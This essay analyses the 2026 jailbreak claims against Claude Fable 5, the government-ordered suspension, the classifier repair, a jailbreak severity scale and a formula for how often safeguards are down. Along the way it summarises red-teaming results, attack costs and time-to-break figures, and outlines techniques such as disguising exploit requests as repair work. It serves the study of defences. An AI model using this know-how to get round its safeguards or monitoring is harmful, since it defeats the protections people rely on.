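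## The withdrawal and repair of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic had to take several of these steps in public in June 2026, after the US government learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. This is the most complete public case of an AI company patching a broken safeguard and returning the model to service, though most of what outsiders know about the repair comes from Anthropic.

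Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5. The two are the same model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback and said it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

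In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". Like Microsoft's engineers in their patent application, it admitted the weakness before anyone had broken its protection. Participants in a bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic hoped to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them widely. It also began keeping business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to study new attacks.

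### Two claims of a jailbreak

Within days, two separate claims appeared that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator made the first publicly, with screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had used prompts to get around the model's refusals, a familiar weakness of language models, but had not defeated the classifiers, which run separately. The company also said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources.

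Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Fable 5 was supposed to have guardrails against helping with cyberattacks and that this restriction "was bypassed within days". The comments under his post suggest that he meant Pliny's claim. His two-sentence post does not discuss whether the model's answers would have helped an attacker, which is what Anthropic disputed.

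The other claim came from researchers at Amazon. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, by presenting the job as ordinary repair work. Their report reached the US government.

### The order of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

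CNAS wrote that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* relayed a similar account from David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, who said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* complained that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, although it had by then read a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

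These accounts are compatible. Anthropic had estimated in 2025 that it could often adjust a classifier in 1 to 10 days, so withdrawing the model was probably the only one of the government's two options it could carry out immediately, even though it did not think the finding justified a withdrawal.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 0 |
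| June 12 | The government issues its order and Anthropic suspends both models | 3 |
| June 26 | The government lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again | 17 |
| June 30 | The government lifts the order | 21 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier | 22 |
| August 7 | Anthropic announces narrower biology safeguards | 59 |
| September 1 | Anthropic publishes its safety tests of Fable 5.1 | 84 |
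| November 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 | 153 |

### The repair

While the model was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic said that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, the Center's researchers agreed that both were extremely strong.

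The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic gave no figure for variations on that technique, which an attacker would try next. It acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

Anthropic has not said when the classifier was ready. The order lasted 18 days, including time for government testing and negotiations, so the engineering probably took less. Microsoft's second patch against FairUse4WM took 17 days, and the tool kept working in the meantime. Nobody could use the reported technique on Fable 5 during its repair, because Anthropic had suspended the model. The burden fell on honest users, as it had on Sky's customers in 2006, and they were without the model for 19 days.

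It isn't clear how much the suspension improved safety. Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. An attacker could therefore have got those results from other models throughout June. After the repair, Anthropic's system still passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

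### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic described the Amazon technique as a borderline case that had entered the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution.

An invented example shows how a margin helps. Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 100, and all harmful requests normally score at least 60. If the company blocks everything from 60 upwards, a disguise that lowers a request's score by 15 points lets through harmful requests that would have scored between 60 and 75. If it blocks everything from 40 upwards, the same disguise lets through only requests that would have scored between 40 and 55, none of which are harmful. An attacker would need to lower the score by more than 20 points to get any harmful request through. However, the lower threshold also blocks every honest customer's request that scores between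 40 and 60.

Real requests do not line up so neatly, because the same work can help a defender or an attacker. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers were meant to distinguish:

| Category | Example | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defenses by breaking in | Block, until it can better verify who is asking |
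| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, or fixing a known vulnerability | Allow, with some false positives |

The margin consists mainly of low-risk dual-use requests, plus some benign ones. According to the company, a jailbreak that unlocks only requests in the margin is minor, and every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was of that kind.

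A large margin means a company blocks more harmless requests, which creates more ways to get past its classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. Each of these bypasses can make news as a jailbreak.

### Was it a jailbreak?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, said the technique in the Amazon research was not a jailbreak. Anthropic had shown her the research, and on June 13 she wrote that it described "capabilities defenders need" (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She found the technique simple but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it (Kahn, 2026, *Fortune*). Moussouris and other security professionals signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls. According to Techzine, more than a hundred experts wanted the government to rescind the order, although Moussouris said she was the only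 outside expert who had read the report.

Whether this was a jailbreak depends on what one thinks a safeguard is for. The researchers got the model to do something its classifiers were supposed to stop, which is a jailbreak by the usual definition. Moussouris was judging whether the classifiers should have stopped it at all. She also told the Washington Examiner that nobody could prevent the technique from working without making the models worse at finding bugs. Anthropic did largely prevent it, but the extra blocked coding requests suggest that she was right about the tradeoff.

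The more important disagreement is over what an attacker could have gained. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves. It is less convincing as evidence that the technique was harmless, because an attacker could have tried it on harder software, where Fable 5 might find flaws that other models miss. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Fable 5, but the comparisons it described covered only the vulnerabilities in the report.

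Officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop. The Executive Brief also relayed a claim by Semafor's unnamed sources that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. It was unclear what evidence supported this suspicion. If it was true, the group had at most three days to use the technique before Anthropic suspended the model.

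The officials' reasoning applies to almost any jailbreak. Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new models. Apple's contracts with the record labels had set a repair period of a few weeks, but Anthropic and the government had not agreed on a period beforehand, so they had to argue about it after the break.

Ma reported that another critic, Ben Murphy of the think tank Institute for Progress, had told his followers that AI companies might keep more models to themselves and talk less openly with the government about vulnerabilities. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the policy volatile and said that cutting off foreign safety institutes would leave everyone less prepared for a shared crisis. The European Union had lost its access to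 Mythos days after Anthropic offered it.

Murphy's worry matters for repair because a company has less reason to invite reports if one report can take its product off the market. Anthropic still invited reports when Fable 5 returned. It opened a new program for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, linked this concession to the company's wish to avoid further delays.

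### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic also responded by drafting a severity scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It began this work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners so that companies and governments could agree on which jailbreaks needed urgent action. Reviewers add up a jailbreak's scores on four axes to find its level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

| Axis | Low score | High score |
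|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

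Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that a vast number of computer systems used. In the hypothetical example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would be serious. A jailbreak that got a model to find the same flaw today would be rated zero, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it and the attacker would gain nothing.

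The Amazon technique, as Anthropic describes it, would also score zero for capability gain. Its simplicity and the publicity around it would then not count, though they might otherwise have earned it high scores for ease of weaponization and discoverability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a rule, having just lost its best model for 19 days over this technique. But the rule is sensible, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is not an emergency, however easy it is.

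The rule has a weakness when several companies' models share a fault, because each company can rate its own jailbreak as harmless by pointing out that the others' models already give the same help. Log4Shell doesn't have this problem because defenders can use the scanners too and have had years to install the fix, whereas the existence of another vulnerable AI model gives them no such protection.

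Reviewers might assign a higher level than the scores produce if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak exposed one critical flaw in widely used software, or if several jailbreaks were much worse when combined.

### Blocking less

Fable 5's safeguards were at their strictest when it returned in July. Since then, Anthropic has mostly tried to make them block less without weakening them.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because improving the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. People who asked about a lab result or a symptom therefore got an answer from a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, with advice from internal and external experts, to detail which harmless uses were exempt. They then retrained the classifier.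 In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

Most of the gain went to patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers could not use it for much of their work. Anthropic thought better rules would not easily solve this. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the microbe it protects against, so a legitimate request can look like a dangerous one. The company said it had checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it gave no figures.

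Anthropic then began allowing every user to ask Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in source code, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its safety tests. The classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, where it more often helps attackers. Two months after repairing Fable 5 to stop the behavior in Amazon's report, Anthropic had decided to allow much of it. This supports Moussouris's view that defenders needed the ability, and makes the June repair look more like a condition for returning to the market than a lasting security measure.

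Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, so Anthropic kept a wide safety margin. It still reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, though more than for Opus 5. Anthropic had found no critical jailbreak of any of the three models, but on its scale a jailbreak is critical only if it is powerful, broad, easy to use and easy to find.

Outside testers looked for lesser attacks. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working attack from that model alone. In four sessions, its testers produced one with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic argued that the second model had supplied the critical steps and that weaker models could probably have done as well unaided. 10a Labs tried more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing usable as a weapon. An automated attacker from the security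 company Gray Swan got useful answers to 2 of 200 questions, both on dual-use subjects. Anthropic had hired Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, but these results are better evidence than a company's assurance because they include partial failures of the safeguards.

There is less public evidence on the robustness of Fable 5.2. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic said that the safeguards were as robust as before. Fable 5.1 had the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, so if the August and November reductions can be combined, biology blocks fell to about 0.15 × 0.6, or 9%, of their level at launch. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different models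 and probably different traffic.

Anthropic still blocks most biology research and authorized penetration testing on Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations that need help with this work can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the company's expanded verification programs.

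## How often the protection is down

Anthropic's customers were without Fable 5 for 19 days, and Microsoft took 17 days to produce its second patch against FairUse4WM. Neither number is enough to tell whether a company is keeping up with its attackers, because that also depends on how soon the next crack comes. A 17-day repair that would be quick if the next crack were five years away is nearly useless if it is five days away.

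A rough measure needs only two averages. Let R be the length of the exposure window in days. Let F be the number of days the repair then holds before somebody finds the next circumvention. A full cycle lasts F + R days, and the protection is down for R of them, so

share of time down = R / (F + R)

If each repair takes 5 days and lasts 20, the protection is down for 5 days in every 25, or 20% of the time. Engineers calculate the share of time a machine is out of service in the same way.

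The share depends only on the ratio of R to F, so halving R helps exactly as much as doubling F. In the example, either change would bring the share down from 20% to about 11%. A company that cannot make its protection harder to break could, in theory, get the same benefit by repairing it twice as fast.

### Where the repair time goes

R covers everything that happens between the break and the block:

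R = detection + building + testing + rollout

If Microsoft learned of FairUse4WM from Engadget's report, detection took six of the nine days before the first patch. It may have known sooner.

An AI classifier takes less than three hours to build and test, but rolling it out can take days. Anthropic also needs time to decide how to respond, based on how widely known the jailbreak is, how good its answers are, what the repair would cost and how much it would disturb honest users. Suppose a provider hears about a jailbreak after two days, builds and tests a new classifier in three hours, and rolls it out over three days. R is then just over five days. Eliminating the building and testing time would shorten R by about 2%, while hearing about the jailbreak a day sooner would shorten it by almost 20%.

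A company can time most of these stages from its own records, but it usually can't tell when someone first had a working jailbreak. Any repair time it publishes is therefore likely to be shorter than the true one.

### Microsoft's 383 days

The dates for FairUse4WM are good enough for a rough estimate. The tool appeared on August 19, 2006, and Microsoft's last well-attested repair came 383 days later, on September 6, 2007, though that second date is uncertain. Three exposure windows in that period ended with a patch from Microsoft, after 9, 17 and 55 days, for a total of 81 days, or 21% of the time.

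Putting averages into the formula gives a lower answer, 15%. The average repair took 27 days, and the two quiet spells between these windows lasted 5 and 297 days, an average of 151, so the share is 27 / (27 + 151). The two answers differ because the period begins with a crack and ends with a patch, so it contains three breaks but only two quiet spells. With so few events, the choice of start and end dates makes a large difference. The 151-day average also poorly describes a system that once held for 5 days and once, by this count, for 297.

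Even the 21% figure makes Microsoft's protection look more effective than it was, because it leaves out version 1.3 of the tool, which reportedly kept working until people installed Windows Media Player 11.

| What counts as broken | Days out of 383 | Share of time down |
|---|---|---|
| The three windows that ended with a patch | 81 | 21% |
| Those windows, plus version 1.3 until Player 11 stopped it | Up to 128 | Up to 33% |
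| A PC that kept Player 10, if no update fixed it | Up to 370 | Up to 97% |

All three counts cover only FairUse4WM, not lark's earlier program, and only PCs that could get the patches. To find out how often its music was exposed, a record label would have needed to ask which customers Microsoft meant.

### One day in five to ten

In May 2025 Anthropic published an estimate of how often the safeguards that stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would be down. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 10% to 20% of the time.

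If the protection is down for a share u of the time and a repair takes time R to make, the repair has to hold for F = R × (1 − u) / u. For u = 1/5, that is 4 times as long as the repair took to make, and for u = 1/10, it is 9 times as long.

| Repair takes | Must hold, for 1 day in 5 | Must hold, for 1 day in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 days | 9 days |
| 5 days | 20 days | 45 days |
| 10 days | 40 days | 90 days |

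Anthropic can often adjust a classifier in 1 to 10 days, the range the table covers. If every repair took one day and held for nine, the protection would be down only 10% of the time, even though attackers would publish about 36 new universal jailbreaks a year. If every repair took ten days, keeping downtime to 10% would require fewer than four new jailbreaks a year.

Which of these two cases is more dangerous depends on the attacker. Anthropic worries most about someone without expert training who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. That person would benefit more from a few ten-day openings than from 36 one-day openings, each of which needs a different jailbreak. But someone who could get a complete plan in a single sitting would only have to wait for the next opening, which is never more than nine days away in the fast case. Anthropic thought the longer kind of attack was much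 more likely, but admitted that it could not be confident about this.

The published version of the report, from which Anthropic removed sensitive material, gives reasons for the estimate but no calculation. Universal jailbreaks for these classifiers had proved hard to find. Fewer people had a reason to look for them, because the classifiers block only a few subjects and honest users who need those subjects can apply for an exemption. Anthropic had also found that training against one kind of jailbreak can stop quite different kinds, so it expected repairs to last longer over time. It treated periods when its output classifiers failed and let harmful answers through as similar to, but worse than, periods with a public jailbreak. If jailbreaks were available much more often than it expected, it would consider more burdensome remedies.

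Microsoft's 21% is just above the top of Anthropic's range, but the two figures measure different things. Microsoft's protection counts as down on any day when a free program could unlock the songs. Anthropic counts only jailbreaks that work across the whole subject, leave the answers detailed and accurate, and can be found with an ordinary internet search. Anthropic's range is also a forecast, while Microsoft's figure is based on past events.

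### What the formula leaves out

A count of public breaks leaves out the ones kept private. SlySoft kept a working disc key in reserve while the licensing authority blacklisted others, and during those months the authority's estimate of its exposure would have been wrong. Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would privately find or buy a universal jailbreak. The attacker would need to have it well before the bounty hunters, hobbyists and professional testers who are also looking for one.

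That argument depends on how many jailbreaks exist. If there are only a few, people searching separately will keep finding the same ones, and testers will soon report a jailbreak that an attacker has kept private. If there are a great many, testers will usually report a different jailbreak from the one an attacker is using. If testers have a 10% chance each month of finding a particular private jailbreak, it will last ten months on average, even if the provider repairs it as soon as they report it.

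The formula also assumes that only one break exists at a time. If several jailbreaks exist at once, blocking one does not restore the protection. If three independent families of jailbreak each work on 5% of days, the chance that at least one works on a given day is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The protection is also down more often if a patch stops only the reported version of an attack. F is then close to zero, and the company can be making repairs constantly without blocking the attack for long.

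The formula also treats a repair as finished when the company releases it. This is nearly true for an AI provider, whose customers all use the same servers, but it was far from true for Microsoft. Version 1.2 of FairUse4WM got past Microsoft's first patch five days after the patch was released. If a subscription service with 30-day licenses and evenly spread renewal dates had required the patch from the first day, only about a sixth of its subscribers would have had to install it in that time. In practice, many shops could not even tell who had the patch. The five days gave them almost no protection, so for them the first two windows were effectively one window of 31 days.

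Finally, a suspended service counts as protected. By this measure, Anthropic's Fable 5 was fully protected while it was suspended from June 12 to July 1, 2026, and so were Sky's films while they were offline. A company can make R very small by switching the product off, so the share of time the protection is down means little without the share of time that honest customers could use the product.

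### How long a safeguard holds

Companies publish their repair times more readily than F. For AI safeguards, the best evidence on F comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system with permission. These tests measure hours of effort, not calendar time. How long a repair holds depends on both the effort a new break takes and the number of people trying.

Anthropic invited the public to attack an early version of its classifiers with eight questions about chemical weapons. On the first question, 339 people got past the classifiers. Only four of them, just over 1%, got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even with a jailbreak that had worked on seven questions, getting an answer to the last one took at least three more hours.

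The attackers also got feedback from an automatic grader on how good each answer was, which a criminal would lack. They needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question. A real attacker who knows little chemistry might not notice a wrong answer.

The successful attackers' answers were usually less detailed than those of a model without safeguards. On the sixth question, they averaged 6.0 points, compared with 9.6 for the unprotected model. Anthropic attributed much of this difference to people moving on as soon as they had passed a question, so it doesn't prove that the jailbreaks made the model less capable. On the second question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unprotected model's.

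In an earlier test, 405 invited attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on another early version without finding a universal jailbreak that made it as informative as an unprotected model. Attackers later spent over 1,700 hours on the redesigned system with the probe, but never got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

A test that finds no breaks still puts an upper limit on how often they can be found. If nobody finds a break in 3,000 hours, the true rate is below about one per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence, by the same statistical rule as for a run of blocked attacks. For 1,700 hours, the limit is about one per 570 hours. The later result is therefore weaker evidence that breaks are rare, even though the system was probably better.

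Suppose that attackers find one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of work and that R is five days. If all the attackers together put in 20 hours a day, a repair holds for 50 days and the protection is down about 9% of the time, which is within Anthropic's estimate. If they put in 100 hours a day, a repair holds for only 10 days and the protection is down 33% of the time, even though the safeguard is equally strong. Anthropic's estimate therefore depends on how many people attack its weapons classifiers, and many hobbyists could push the share up without anyone becoming more skilled.

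The real figure may be worse than one per 1,000 hours. The four people who succeeded in the public challenge took about 50 hours each. The deployed system may also have been easier to beat than those in these early tests, because Anthropic gave it smaller classifiers and a stricter limit on false positives. Before the 2025 launch, Anthropic's bounty program and other testers found several methods that could extract information about weapons, though most gave badly degraded answers. Anthropic said it had effective repairs for all of them.

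### The British tests

Professional attackers are much faster. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes tests of two leading AI systems released six months apart. An expert at the institute needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first across a wide range of requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new, complicated attack. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, on 98% and 89% of requests.

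This is about a 40-fold increase in half a year, but it is based on only two systems. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. It also reports that these jailbreaks extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, which suggests that jailbreaking does not leave a model too confused to be useful.

Seven hours is less than one working day. If experts this skilled attacked a system continuously and found a new universal jailbreak every day, each repair would have to take less than three hours to keep the protection down no more than 10% of the time, or at most six hours to meet the 20% limit. Anthropic can build and test a classifier that fast, but it can't count on deploying it in that time. The published safeguards therefore work partly because very few people are this skilled, and most of those who are report what they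 find. The institute expected a novice to need far longer than seven hours.

The results also vary with the kind of harmful request. For one model, a universal jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for another kind of request. The institute's red-team lead gave the same figures in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, and attributed the difference to the companies' investment in a few subjects. This is why a model can look robust in its developer's safety report while people post its toxic answers online soon after its release. A single figure for how often a company's protection is down would leave out this variation, just as a single figure for Windows Media DRM leaves out the people who kept Player 10.

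Safeguards also differ between providers. For the same category of request, the time needed to get past them differed by a factor of about ten between two recent models. Companies seem to get longer-lasting safeguards only by working on them. The AI Security Institute found almost no sign that safeguards improve by themselves as models become more capable. When it compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

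The institute's 2026 results concern cyberattacks, and its testers still needed only hours to get past the safeguards. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), they got past those on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours that spring and obtained hacking tips. Over the following months the institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards between them. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that the testers found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some of these worked for long tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and developing an attack on it, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

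The testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and the reasoning of the model that enforced them, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labeled each request. A criminal would have to guess all of this, so F for public jailbreaks should be longer than a few hours, though nobody knows by how much. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before the model went on sale, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. This fits the case where a patch fixes only one version of an attack, and it suggests that a great many jailbreaks are left to find.

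### What a break costs

The nonprofit research group FAR.AI measured the same thing in money for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It broke known jailbreaks into components and built software that recombined them into new attacks. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker using this software would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

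Finding an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every subject tested cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. The software found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

The formula isn't much use for the two weaker models, because FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for them, some made from components that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. The models' developers could block one jailbreak every day and still be exposed all the time, until they changed the defense itself. FAR.AI considered this fixable, because other companies already use defenses against every kind of attack it tested.

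For the two stronger models, the result fits Anthropic's estimate fairly well. A hobbyist is unlikely to spend $14,000 on a jailbreak and then publish it for nothing. But the sum would not deter a criminal gang or a government, and neither would have any reason to publish the result. FAR.AI also warned that its figures assume a low-effort attacker. On some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The British institute's success against GPT-5.6 shows that specialists can break a model within hours even if it resists cheap automated attacks.

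### Whether AI helps attackers or repairers more

Attacks are being automated too. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. If AI sped up breaking and repairing by the same factor, F and R would shrink together and the share of time down would not change, but they may not shrink at the same rate.

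Finding a jailbreak is mostly a matter of searching, which more computers can speed up, but they can't speed up every stage of a repair. Suppose a repair (R) takes 5 days: 1 day for building and testing, and 4 for people to confirm the report, agree on a response and roll it out. If finding a jailbreak (F) takes 45 days, the protection is down 10% of the time. If AI then makes searching, building and testing ten times faster, F falls to 4.5 days but R falls only to 4.1, and the protection is down nearly half the time. Sangfor had this problem on a small scale because its automated updates still waited for a person to confirm the threat and review the result.

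However, the provider can also search for jailbreaks before anyone else has the model. OpenAI spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip, looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It tested the best attack it found on tasks that involved reproducing software vulnerabilities. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack hardly reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's repairs.

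None of the company's customers was exposed to that jailbreak, because the company repaired it before the release. When this works, it lengthens F rather than shortening R, since outsiders have to find something the company's own search missed. It also lets a provider keep the benefit of earlier repairs. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that it was retesting its next model, GPT-6 Astra, against every jailbreak from previous rounds and attacking it with newer automated tools. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that the other safeguards would have to catch fell from 41% to 8.5%, at least among the kinds of attack OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra came out two days later, again called the model much more robust but did not estimate how long a determined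 attacker would need.

Despite OpenAI's automated search, the British testers broke GPT-5.6 in every round and, judging from the published accounts, used far less computing than OpenAI had. These human experts, who had inside knowledge, evidently looked in places that the automated search had missed. As automated tools improve, attackers may start to search those places too, but so may OpenAI.

The provider also has the advantage that attackers must use its service. An automated attack on a hosted model may involve thousands of harmful requests, and a provider that keeps records can notice them, ban the accounts and train on the prompts. Viodentia, by contrast, could work on Microsoft's software at home without Microsoft knowing. Automated attacks may therefore be quicker to detect, particularly when they rely on many crude attempts, and detection is the stage with the most time to save.

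AI probably helps the provider more than the attacker when jailbreaks are easy to find and soon become public, as are those covered by Anthropic's estimate. A skilled attacker who makes few requests, spreads them over many accounts and tells nobody would gain more from better search tools than the provider gains from faster repairs, because the provider can't start a repair until it knows about the jailbreak. OpenAI runs its rapid-response program around the clock, but that shortens only the time between detection and repair.

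## Who runs the safeguard, and what it has to decide

Microsoft's IBX ran on the customer's PC, but an AI provider runs its safeguards on its own servers. This makes attacks easier to notice and gives the provider several kinds of control that Microsoft lacked.

DRM software makes a much easier decision than a safety classifier does. It checks whether a customer has a valid license, which is a matter of fact. A classifier has to estimate whether a request is harmful, often without any information about who sent it or why.

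### What the provider controls

An attacker who has neither the model nor the classifier has no hidden key to look for. But someone who stole the model could run it without a classifier. In 2025 Anthropic thought such a theft would be very hard for the vast majority of attackers. In its system card for Fable 5, however, it wrote that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting at the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by theft.

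A provider can give every user a new safeguard at once, but sometimes chooses not to. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a measure against distillation, the training of a competing model on Claude's answers, which are often collected through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic blocked one well-known technique for new developer accounts but exempted existing accounts until later models, to avoid disrupting customers' software. Distillers who already had accounts could presumably keep using it until then.

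The provider can also ban accounts when its records show repeated attempts, but a ban matters little to someone with thousands of them.

A Windows Media license server that rejected a customer's IBX could only refuse the license. An AI provider can instead pass a flagged request to a weaker model. In Anthropic's own apps, this happens automatically and a notice names the model that answered. Developers who connect their own programs to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted in to the weaker model. Because a person whose harmless question triggers the classifier can still get an answer from the weaker model, Anthropic can accept more false alarms than it could if it refused every flagged request.

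As a last resort, the provider can withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. The drawbacks are serious, though, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

### Where that control runs out

Many customers reach Claude through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic depends on these companies much as Microsoft depended on music shops. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic restored it on its own services first and promised to restore it on the cloud services as quickly as possible. In October, Amazon's service, Bedrock, still had no way for people to review automated safety warnings. Anthropic normally requires such reviews for customers with reduced safeguards, so on Bedrock it offered reduced safeguards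 only to customers it had already exempted from its data retention rules.

Those rules exist because an attacker can spread a task over many sessions and accounts, so that no single request looks suspicious. The provider can connect the requests only if it keeps records of them. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many companies found it difficult to use models that required record keeping, especially in regulated industries, where strict rules govern who may see legal or medical material. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a solution that would keep the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic's software would scan them for misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff, so nobody at Anthropic would have to read the records. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the models without any retention.

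OpenAI was testing a similar system in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would receive a narrow safety signal but not the prompts or answers behind it.

These systems should work well against people who have stolen a company's login details, because the company wants to stop them. Anthropic's version will be less useful if the company itself is misusing the model, because the warnings go to the company's own staff. Both versions may also slow repairs, because rapid response starts with an example of the new jailbreak, and a provider that receives only a warning has nothing to train on unless the customer hands over the prompt.

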